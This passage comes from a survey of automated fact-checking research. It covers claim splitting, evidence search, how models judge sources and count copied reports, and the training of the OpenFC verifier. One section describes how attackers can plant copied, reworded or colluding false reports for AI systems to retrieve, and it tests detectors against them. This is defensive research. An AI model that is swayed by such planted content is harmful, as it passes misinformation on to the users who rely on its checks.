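On WiCE, splitting claims with FActScore's instructions raised the accuracy of AlignScore, a weak verifier, by two points and lowered MiniCheck's by nine. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. AlignScore was barely better than guessing with or without splitting, so its gain is weak evidence for splitting. The MiniCheck results are more informative because the same verifier lost accuracy on short claims it already judged well and gained about two points on long answers it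 judged badly, as long as the parts were not too small.

Some of the damage came from bad splits, which had vague parts, repeated parts or parts that changed the meaning. When a model checked FActScore-style splits for these errors and corrected them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9 to about 67, slightly better than without splitting.

Over-splitting also appears in *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026). Tran and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to split claims while preserving names, numbers and reporting verbs such as "said". A fine-tuned version of the same model then judged the parts. The researchers compared its accuracy on these parts with its accuracy on whole claims and on parts made with FActScore's instructions.

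| Dataset | Whole claim | CREDENCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

Most FEVER claims state a single fact, so splitting them could not help. FActScore's instructions lowered scores by nine points on FEVER and by almost twenty on CovidFact. CREDENCE avoided those losses and made large gains on LIAR-PLUS, which contains political claims, and on SciFact.

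The SciFact gain of nearly 26 points should be read with some caution. The test had 124 refuted claims and 64 supported ones, so always answering "refuted" would have been right 66% of the time, well above the verifier's 54.1% accuracy on whole claims. Tran and colleagues attribute the gain to claims that bundle several statements, in which evidence for the true statements obscures the false one. But by their own count, only 12% of the claims join separate statements with a conjunction. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the verifier accepted too many whole claims, and judging each claim in three parts gave it three chances to reject the claim.

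That explanation assumes that one refuted part is enough to reject a claim. Tran and colleagues describe their rule as a majority vote in one place and as "any refuted part refutes" in another. In their worked example, a claim about a gene has two supported parts and one refuted part, so it counts as "refuted" only under the second rule.

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, found much smaller effects on SciFact. Splitting claims into single facts raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered Gemma2-9B's by 2.2. Both models had scored about 70% or more on whole claims. Across those two models and four datasets, splitting into single facts raised accuracy four times and lowered it four times, never by much more than five points.

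Dey and Collomosse also tried a fixed scheme that sorts every claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on FEVER fell from 88.7% to 61.1% with this scheme, whereas splitting claims into single facts raised it to 93.3%. Short claims don't have six separate things to check, and a part such as "when" means little without the rest of the sentence.

Splitting can lower accuracy but improve the evidence cited for verdicts. On 5PILS, a dataset with several documents per claim, the rigid method cut Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.4% to 69.3%. But the share of its "supported" verdicts whose cited evidence implied the claim rose from 34.9% to 66.4%, according to an automatic checker. Many of the correct verdicts on whole claims had therefore rested on evidence that did not justify them. Splitting is worse for someone who only needs the verdict, but it might be better for someone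 who has to defend the verdict to an editor.

### Finding evidence for each part

Splitting a claim can only help the search if it produces the right questions. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) tries to recover the questions that professional fact-checkers asked. Its dataset, QuanTemp++, contains about 15,000 claims involving numbers or dates. For each claim, GPT-3.5-turbo used the fact-checker's published reasoning to generate search queries that could have led to it. After filtering, there were an average of 6.8 queries per claim.

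The paper's example is a claim that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, broke election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on 6 April 2021. The rules ban campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote. The rally was legal because that part of Howrah voted on 10 April. The queries therefore include one about where in Howrah people were voting and one about the ban, neither of which is in the claim.

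V and colleagues then compared these queries with a search for the claim itself and with ordinary splitting methods. They measured recall, the share of relevant evidence that appears in the top ten results, and used macro-F1 to score the verdicts.

| Search method | Recall | Macro-F1 | F1 on true claims | F1 on conflicting claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 0.32 | 55.3 | 53.4 | 31.0 |
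| Yes-or-no questions written from the claim | 0.32 | 56.5 | 53.8 | 35.8 |
| Small model trained to imitate the reconstructed queries | 0.31 | 57.3 | 53.6 | 37.0 |
| Queries reconstructed from the fact-check | 0.54 | 58.9 | 45.7 | 50.3 |

Ordinary splitting found no more of the relevant evidence than searching for the claim itself. The reconstructed queries found far more, but the comparison favours them because V and colleagues had used the same queries to collect the evidence that counts as relevant. The results with these queries are also an upper limit, since the queries depend on the finished fact-check, which nobody has when starting to check a claim.

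The verdicts improved much less than the search did. The reconstructed queries improved verdicts only on "conflicting" claims, which are partly true and partly false, while the score for true claims fell. Some of that improvement may not come from the evidence, because a model given only the wording of the claims scored 47.4 on the conflicting ones.

Evidence must also be matched to the part of the claim it addresses. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news, which they split into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled every part and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours as true or false with different kinds of help.

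| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.56 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.55 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |

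The last row is the closest to everyday use, where nobody has labelled the parts or marked the evidence, and it is clearly the worst. The two scores with the model's own labels come from a smaller test set, so small differences from the other rows mean little. On two other datasets, Akhter and colleagues gave the model the parts without labels and repeated all the evidence. Macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, but barely changed on COVID-Fact.

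Even when the model had the correct label for every part, the score reached only 0.63. Akhter and colleagues let the model combine the labels instead of using a fixed rule, and either it did this poorly or the verdicts on the rumours didn't follow neatly from their parts. A strict rule that rejected every claim with a "false" part would have rejected many true claims, because only about 28% of the parts that Qwen labelled false really were false.

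Akhter and colleagues recommend verifiers that withhold a label when uncertain. Their comparison doesn't show whether this improves results, though the idea is sensible in principle. When each part had its own evidence, Qwen led to a score of 0.60. A second verifier, which withheld labels more than twice as often as Qwen, led to a score of 0.58, and its results varied widely between runs.

### What splitting loses

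A program could reasonably split the Norland claim into "unemployment in Norland halved", "Norland cut taxes in 2021" and "the institute reported this". All three are true, so factual precision is 100% and every combination rule accepts the claim. The error was in the word "after", which none of the parts includes. Hu and colleagues list missing relationships of this kind, including causes and contrasts, among the errors that turned correct verdicts into wrong ones.

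Splitting a claim can also remove information about who said what. Tran and colleagues describe a claim that a Facebook post says a series of 11 photos shows the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore's instructions produced parts with a weaker link to the post. In another case, "said they thought" became a plain statement of belief. In both cases, the verifier may check the wrong statement.

One repair is to check the evidence against the whole claim again after judging the parts. When Dey and Collomosse added this step to their rigid method, it recovered 53% of the accuracy lost to splitting. They also added a separate check for verdicts pieced together from documents about different events, where one supports the "who" and another the "when", because the first step does not reliably catch them. Neither step can supply a fact that no document in the collection mentions.

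Omissions are harder because there may be no false part to find. Suppose the institute had written: "Norland cut taxes in 2021. Unemployment has now halved from its peak." Both sentences are true, so a system that split the claim and verified each part perfectly would still label it "supported". But most readers would conclude that the tax cut came before the whole fall and probably caused it, because the institute left out that the peak was in 2020. *SoK* makes the general point that a split can preserve the truth of a claim without preserving what it implies.

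A fact-checker would ask what the reader is meant to conclude and which date is missing. Chen and colleagues' annotators could work from PolitiFact's reasoning, and the queries in QuanTemp++ were also reconstructed with access to fact-checkers' reasoning. A system that starts with only the claim has to generate the questions itself, perhaps by reading some evidence and then searching again, as V and colleagues suggest.

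### Which claims and verifiers benefit

Splitting helps most with long answers and with claims that join several statements, each with its own evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system often left a statement with several parts whole and accepted it on evidence for only some of them. Claims that already state a single fact gain almost nothing from splitting, and splitting them finely can make them vaguer.

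No single set of instructions suits both kinds of claim, so *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a small model to decide how finely to split each claim for a particular verifier. Eldifrawi and colleagues take a cruder precaution and instruct the splitting model not to split single facts.

Splitting a claim can help most when the verifier struggles with the whole claim, and stronger verifiers seem to need it less. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into questions lowered performance when the verifier reasoned through each claim several times. Those attempts already covered different aspects of the claim, and some of the questions led the model to side issues.

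Most of the models in these comparisons are small or date from 2024, so the results can't show how much splitting would help the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence is GauntletScore's near-tie with one of its own models, but that doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because GauntletScore also relies on agreement between models.

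## Experiments on judging and cross-checking sources

Splitting a claim and searching for each part helps only if the evidence comes from reliable sources. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, told people to put glue on their pizza, apparently because the model had mistaken a Reddit joke for real advice. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) mentions that episode when introducing a test of whether models treat an encyclopedia differently from a joke or a story.

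### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

The SMeL (Synthetic Media Literacy) Test asks about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that models can't already know the answers. GPT-4o wrote documents about them in the style of seven sources. The most reliable were Encyclopedia Britannica and the *New York Times*, and the least reliable were the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site and unattributed conspiratorial texts. Each document carried a label with its supposed source, and the instructions told the model to ignore untrustworthy ones. There were three tasks:

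- **Abstaining:** the only relevant document is unreliable, so the model should say that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving a contradiction:** a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
- **Filtering:** the model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out anything that only the unreliable one states.

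The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was in the style of 4chan. Britannica was the reliable source in the second and third rows.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | 90.5% | 99.5% | 37.3% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Resolving a contradiction | 18.3% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Filtering | 45.7% | 19.7% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 40.7% |

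When asked directly, every model could identify the better sources. Most applied this judgment when a better answer was available, but not when the only available answer was a bad one. The abstaining task counts any answer as a failure, so a model that gave the figure with a warning about 4chan would presumably get no credit. The filtering failures are harder to excuse. In one case, Gemini planned to use a fan-fiction story only if another source supported it. No other source did, but its summary still named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program" from the story.

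Larger models were not reliably better. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters clearly beat the 4-billion version only when an unattributed text contradicted a reliable one. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models trained to reason before answering did better on all three tasks, but their figures clearly support this only for contradictions. The reasoning model o3 was no better than GPT-4o at abstaining, and it included material from 4chan in its summaries about twice as often.

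They also tried 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a trivial contradiction about, for example, the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of these, against an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents. Fake news is closer in style to Reuters than 4chan is to Britannica, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognising style. Gemini failed on 24.0%, but nearly all of those failures were "I don't know" answers. One of these answers described the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still didn't choose between the two. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may fail much less often.

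### The text and the name on it

In earlier work that looked at the text alone, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave models two real web paragraphs with opposite answers to each. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers then had a model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Opening the paragraph with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised it substantially.

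People are a poor standard here, although Wan and colleagues regard this as a gap between models and people. References at the foot of a page misled the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study, so a model loses little by ignoring them. But the publisher also controls how relevant a page is to the question. The experiment can't show whether models use what they know about publishers, because the prompts left out the web addresses.

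Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, added the names. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. Their measure was how far the attribution moved the probability of choosing table A's answer:

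$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{sources not named})$$

The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Of the 13 models, 11 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. So models give weight to a source when they have no other basis for choosing between two answers.

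This is still very different from lateral reading. The sources were invented, so nobody could look them up, and the preference was for names that sound institutional. Such a preference would also favor advocacy groups with institutional-sounding names, such as the American College of Pediatricians and the Employment Policies Institute.

### The sources that search returns

A model can only weigh the pages that its search returns. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied this with real questions that people had asked chatbots. They separated factual questions from analytical ones, which call for comparison or advice. They looked up the retrieved news and information sites on Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website that rates outlets. An automatic fact-checker scored the answers to factual questions, written with and without search, from 0 to 1.

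| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly credible sources, factual questions | 77.0% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| Highly credible sources, analytical questions | 75.8% | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Different sites retrieved, factual questions | 802 | 4,950 | 5,844 |
| Factuality without search | 0.890 | 0.867 | 0.878 |
| Factuality with search | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.852 |

Only Gemini's factuality showed a statistically significant improvement with search. Gemini also had the highest factuality score with search but the smallest share of highly credible sources, so better sources did not mean more accurate answers here or in *NewsBench*. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because the fact-checker ran on a small OpenAI model and made mistakes.

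GPT-5.4 may lead on credibility partly because it keeps returning to a short list of well-known sites. That is sensible for common questions but could fail on obscure ones, where the best evidence may be on a site nobody has rated.

### Supplying lateral reading as a step

If models don't investigate sources on their own, a developer can do it for them and put the result in the prompt. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) describes a system that does this by writing a media background check, a short description of an outlet's owner, funding, known leanings and record with fact-checkers. The system ran seven fixed searches about the outlet, extracted an answer from each result, and had a language model combine the answers into the description.

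GPT-3.5's descriptions lacked detail. With search, they matched 26.1% of the facts in the human-written descriptions, compared with 22.7% from memory. The scoring was noisy, and even the human-written descriptions scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves. GPT-3.5 most often left out names, such as the editor's.

Even so, 11 researchers who tested the background checks found them useful. They answered questions from pairs of conflicting web pages and rated how hard it was to decide which page to trust, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The average rating fell from 2.88 without the checks to 1.95 with them. In a separate test, GPT-4 answered questions from a single page, with and without a background check on the publisher. The researchers preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without it in 26. They also rated the answers with checks as less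 misleading (1.57 against 2.58 on a five-point scale).

When asked which answer gave a better understanding of the topic, a small group of specialist researchers chose the one with the check 69 times and the one without it 56 times, a difference that could easily be chance. These are opinions, and Schlichtkrull did not report whether the check made the answers more accurate.

The benefit probably comes from the outside information. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before an open OpenAI model rewrote its answers. The score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

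Zhang and Pradeep (2023) built *ReadProbe*, a tool for readers. The user pastes in a text, and a language model writes five questions that the text raises but doesn't answer. The tool searches Bing for each question, takes the top three results, and writes an answer of up to 100 words with citations. In the published example, a post claims that vaccines contain microchips and are killing young people. The five questions cover deaths, microchips, mRNA and future vaccines. None is about who wrote the post, so in that case the tool checked the claims but not the source.

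Pilot users liked the tool, but Zhang and Pradeep say only a larger study with a control group could show that it helps. DRAGUN has since turned much the same task into a shared test.

### The arithmetic of independent sources

Investigating one source can lower or raise trust in it, but triangulation depends on how several sources relate to one another. Suppose a source is four times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. Its report then favours the claim 4 to 1. For independent sources, these ratios multiply:

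$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \text{ratio}_1 \times \text{ratio}_2 \times \text{ratio}_3$$

Starting from even odds, three independent sources that each multiply the odds by 4 raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If all three reprinted the same press release, the second and third add nothing, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

"Independent" here means that an error in one source makes an error in another no more likely. Real newspapers often fall somewhere in between. In the Norland example, a reporter might start from the institute's press release but also telephone an economist. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, model this with a source that may itself be wrong and several reports that pass on its view, each with occasional errors of its own. Applying their model to three agreeing reports, each right 80% of the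 time, gives these results:

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 0.3 | 9.1 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 (copies) | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a modest correlation between reports removes most of the benefit of having several. A checker who finds three partly related reports should be somewhat more confident than with one, but far less confident than with three independent reports.

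### Whether models notice copies

Copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-identical article from another outlet. They call this a lower bound because many of the partner articles were outside the sample. In a sample they labelled, most of the true matches were agency stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner.

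They then showed four models reports from invented outlets and asked the models whether false statements about invented people were true. The table gives the share of 80 false statements that each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical, with a note that they reprint one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
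| Three differently worded | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

A model that counted sources correctly would accept a claim as often with one report as with three copies of it. Llama and phi4, both small open models, accepted claims far more often with three copies, and a note saying that the reports were reprints had almost no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% with one report to 76% with three copies, which was not a statistically significant increase, but it reached 100% when the reports were reworded. With the note, Gemini rejected every claim, including true ones, although one wire story is still some evidence. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

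Schuster and colleagues found that models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. When two social media users gave the same table, the 13 models moved towards it and away from a government source by an average of 34 points. The shift was 30 points when one user's table appeared twice, but only 6 when a single table named both users. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Fine-tuning one small model and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect by up to 79.2%, but also altered its original preferences somewhat.

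Strong current models can calculate a probability from several reports if someone tells them how the sources are related. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources, along with the reports' reliability and the exact degree of dependence, and asked for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct answer in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, giving three fully dependent reports the weight of about 2.9 independent ones. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the starting probability.

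The usual advice to count each source once did not always help. In their version, Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed this instruction exactly, which made their answers worse whenever the later reports contained new information. The same instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies. Fact-checkers are right to count reprints as one source, but a model that applies this rule to every pair of articles with a common origin will discard evidence.

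This experiment tested only calculation, because the model was given the error correlation between sources. On the open web, it would have to work out for itself that two articles have an error correlation of, say, 0.3, using agency credits, shared quotations or ownership records.

### Planted and coordinated content

Anyone who publishes false pages for AI systems to find can exploit the same weakness. An attacker can repeat a claim, reword it and match it to the questions that people are likely to ask. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to a statement, even when nothing confirms that origin. It also reports that models adopt a false statement more readily if it matches a wrong answer they already found plausible, so a believable lie is more likely to work than an outlandish one.

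Metales and colleagues simulated three attacks on a model that learns from a month of news. In the first, a false report had ten verbatim copies. In the second, the copies were reworded. In the third, two outlets agreed on the same lie without copying each other. The table shows the share of claims accepted under different rules.

| Rule | True claims | Lies: copies | Lies: reworded copies | Lies: collusion |
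|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept after two apparently separate sources | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| phi4 judges all the reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4 judges one report from each group of copies | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |

Counting reports was the worst policy, since it admitted every copied lie and only a quarter of the truths, many of which came from a single source. Counting apparently separate sources failed for a more interesting reason. The software that linked copies caught 92% of them, but an attacker with ten copies needs it to miss only one:

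$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$$

Rewording defeats this software completely. It did not link any of the 200 articles rewritten by each of three language models to their originals. Metales and colleagues therefore tried comparing names, dates and figures, on the theory that independent reporters usually find something new. Their score is the share of such items in a later report that the earlier one lacks:

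$$\text{novelty} = \frac{\text{items only in the later report}}{\text{all items in the later report}}$$

A score below 0.4 marks the later report as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add their own details.

When both detectors ran on 15,084 real articles containing inserted claims, phi4 accepted 9% of copied lies and 14% of rewritten ones, down from between 57% and 67%. It still accepted 34% when the rewrites included invented details. With the detectors running, acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. Neither detector can stop collusion, because there is no copy to find. Lateral reading might reveal it by checking who owns the two outlets.

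These simulations assume that the planted reports reach the model. A real attacker also has to get a search engine to return them, though this isn't always difficult. Schlichtkrull searched Google for ten claims that fact-checkers had refuted, and the original source of the misinformation was on the first page of results for six of them. For the other four, another page supporting the claim was easy to find. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, since Schlichtkrull had picked claims whose sources a search engine could find.

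### Disputes over source ratings

A developer could avoid much of this by letting models use only highly rated sources, as RealTiCheck's news filter roughly does. The usual objection is that this brings in the raters' biases. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that Media Bias/Fact Check is limited to Western sources and recommend replacing it for tests in other languages. The site also covered only 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's tests with people and GPT-4, and nine of those 29 entries were incomplete.

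More complete ratings would not fully answer the objection. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Lobbyists can capture institutions, and people from marginalised groups may be more credible about their own circumstances than the institutions that speak about them. Expertise also varies by subject. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although newspapers generally rank above individuals.

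One reply is that the ratings need only reflect whether an outlet's factual statements are usually accurate. Ahdritz and Kleiman use this standard, and accept that a trustworthy outlet may be ideologically biased or selective. Few people would object to ranking Britannica above fan fiction on that basis. But the standard doesn't help with the Norland institute, whose statements may all be accurate even though its selection of them misleads.

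Another approach is to choose raters who are subject to inspection. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) measured how often models agreed with fact-checkers who had passed the IFCN's yearly assessment. Balanced accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 to 80% for the largest. They call this alignment with trusted sources rather than truthfulness, because trusted publishers also make mistakes.

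Schlichtkrull's approach is more persuasive. The background checks keep the facts behind the site's ratings of bias and credibility, such as who owns an outlet and which of its stories failed a fact-check, but leave out the ratings themselves. A reader can verify that an employers' federation funds the Norland institute, but can't verify "low credibility" in the same way. Somebody still has to choose which facts to include, and those facts come from sources that may need checking too. Schlichtkrull concedes that this regress has no end and that a background check can help only a reader who already trusts some sources. One suggested remedy is to let readers expand any part of a check to see what it is based on. Readers can't do this with a filter, because they never learn which sources it removed.

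## Training a model to carry out a fact-check

OpenFC is the fullest recent attempt to train a verification policy instead of fixing the steps of a check in advance. Wang and colleagues built it from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and published it in September 2026.

### Two tools and two filters

OpenFC's search tool sends queries to Google and returns a ranked list of addresses and snippets. The visit tool takes one address and a question. A second small model reads the page and gives OpenFC only a summary, which includes the relevant passages and whether the page is reporting a statement, quoting it or making it. OpenFC can make up to 30 calls per claim, and one search call can include three queries.

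Two filters limit what the tools return during both training and testing. One removes all pages published after the claim and all pages whose date the software can't determine. The other blocks 29 fact-checking and related websites, including Snopes, PolitiFact and Full Fact, as well as any address containing a phrase such as "/fact-check". Ordinary reporting from news organisations that also publish fact-checks stays available.

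The filters are a sensible response to leaked evidence, since a model that can read PolitiFact's verdict has little incentive to learn other ways of checking a claim. But they also hinder lateral reading. They block Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets, and may exclude many "About" pages and reference entries because these have no clear publication date. Checker A, who traced minimumwage.com to a public relations firm through an "About Us" page and a SourceWatch entry, might have found both missing. OpenFC's version of the web is better for learning to find evidence about a claim than for learning to find out who is behind a website.

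### Learning from corrected checks

Reinforcement learning works badly if the model almost never succeeds, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on good examples. To produce them, they had a mid-sized research model, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, check claims from the training portions of AVeriTeC (real claims from fact-checking sites), QuanTemp++ (claims with numbers or dates) and SciFact (scientific claims). A stronger model, GPT-5.1, reviewed each step before it took effect.

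Suppose the research model has found the Norland institute's press release and proposes to stop with "supported". GPT-5.1 receives the claim, the cutoff date, the previous step and its result, and the proposal. It can keep the proposal or modify it. Here it should modify the proposal, because nothing found so far gives the unemployment rate at the time of the tax cut. It can rewrite the reasoning or replace a poor search, but it can't supply its own verdict, so the research model has to continue from the corrected reasoning. The review starts at the second step, so there is always a real search result to judge the proposal against.

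GPT-5.1 never saw the reference verdicts, but Wang and colleagues used them afterwards to select checks. They kept a check only if it ended in the reference verdict, used the tools correctly and made more than three calls. They therefore discarded any check that reached a different verdict, even if the check was careful and the verdict defensible. This left 4,361 checks, of which 1,997 ended in "refuted", 1,491 in "supported", 591 in "conflicting evidence" and 282 in "not enough information".

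The review raised accuracy by 0.4 points on AVeriTeC, 3.0 on QuanTemp++ and 5.9 on SciFact, compared with fine-tuning on unreviewed checks. GPT-5.1 was instructed to look for unsupported reasoning, invented sources, wasteful searches and premature verdicts. It was not asked to check who had published the evidence or whether two pages shared an origin.

### The reward

For the second stage, the fine-tuned model tried each training claim three times, and the researchers dropped the claims it got right every time. After balancing the labels, they had 7,483 training examples. The model had solved 4,794 of these on one or two tries and had never solved the other 2,689. Some claims must appear more than once, because the set has 556 "not enough information" examples from AVeriTeC, which has only 282 training claims with that label.

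The model then made eight attempts at each claim, and a formula scored every attempt:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \omega\, R_{\text{tool}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for any other. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 0.05 if the model wrote its reasoning and commands in the required form. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is a bonus of at most 0.15 for an economical search, and $\omega$ sets how much of the bonus an attempt gets:

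$$\omega = 2^{-\lfloor (t - t_{\min})/2 \rfloor}, \text{ but never more than 1}$$

Here $t$ is the number of calls in the attempt, and $t_{\min}$ is the number in the shortest correct attempt with more than three calls. The half-brackets mean rounding down, so the bonus halves with every two extra calls. An attempt with three calls or fewer gets no bonus, and no attempt gets one if none of the correct attempts has more than three calls.

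Suppose an attempt reaches the right verdict in eight calls and the shortest eligible attempt took five. Half the difference of three rounds down to one, so $\omega$ is one half. With the full bonus available, the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.125. The table shows this attempt in an invented group of eight attempts at the Norland claim.

| Attempts | Verdict | Calls | Tool bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
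| One | Right | 5 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| One | Right | 8 | 0.075 | 1.125 |
| One | Right | 3 | 0 | 1.05 |
| One | Wrong | 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Four | Wrong | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |

The model learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the rest of its group. The training algorithm calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.47 and the standard deviation is 0.51, so the eight-call attempt has an advantage of about 1.3, and its steps become more likely. If all eight attempts had earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from the claim.

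Wang and colleagues then multiply the advantage by 1.5 if the reference verdict is "not enough information" and by 1.2 if it is "conflicting evidence". These labels are rarer and harder, and a model can get most of the reward without using them. The weights change how far the model moves towards the best attempt in a group, but not which attempt is best. Without the weights, the learning signal for "not enough information" fell almost to zero during training.

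Oddly, the formula as published also gives the tool bonus to wrong attempts if another attempt at the same claim was right. The bonuses are small, but they mean that the wrong attempt with five tool calls loses less than the wrong attempts with three.

A larger problem is that the reward doesn't depend on whether the model used credible sources, although the model is instructed to prefer them. The formula counts only the verdict, the format and the number of calls. An attempt that opened the institute's press release and two newspaper rewrites of it, then guessed "refuted", would score as well as one that found the statistics office's figures.

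### How much each stage added

The trained model was tested on held-out claims from the same three datasets and on claims from three others not used in training. Of the new datasets, ClaimPlus has 160 recent claims on many subjects, Climate-FEVER has claims about climate change, and HealthFC has health claims that medical experts judged against clinical research. The table shows average accuracy for models with access to search.

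| Model | Datasets used in training | New datasets | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.8% | 42.4% | 50.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 66.6% | 48.9% | 57.7% |
| After reinforcement learning (OpenFC) | 84.1% | 56.7% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 56.1% | 65.0% |

OpenFC outscored GPT-5.4, a far larger model with no special training for this task, but almost all of its lead came from datasets with the kinds of claim OpenFC had trained on. It led by about ten points on those datasets and by less than one point on the others.

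The comparison with GPT-5.4 isn't quite fair to OpenFC, because GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's own search, where the two filters did not apply. On ClaimPlus, GPT-5.4 identified every supported claim, as one might expect of a model that could read the published fact-checks. Training still improved the 8-billion-parameter model, which started 14 points lower and drew level with GPT-5.4 on unfamiliar claims.

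OpenFC's absolute scores on the new datasets are less impressive. It scored 57.3% on HealthFC, where always answering "not enough information" would score 56.4%, and 47.2% on Climate-FEVER, where always answering "supported" would score 42.7%. It clearly beat giving the same answer every time only on ClaimPlus, where it scored 65.6%.

Wang and colleagues also trained versions without the label weights or the tool bonus. The table gives accuracy on two training datasets and on ClaimPlus, with the average number of calls per claim.

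| Training | AVeriTeC | QuanTemp++ | ClaimPlus (new) | Searches | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 66.2% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 7.2 | 2.7 |
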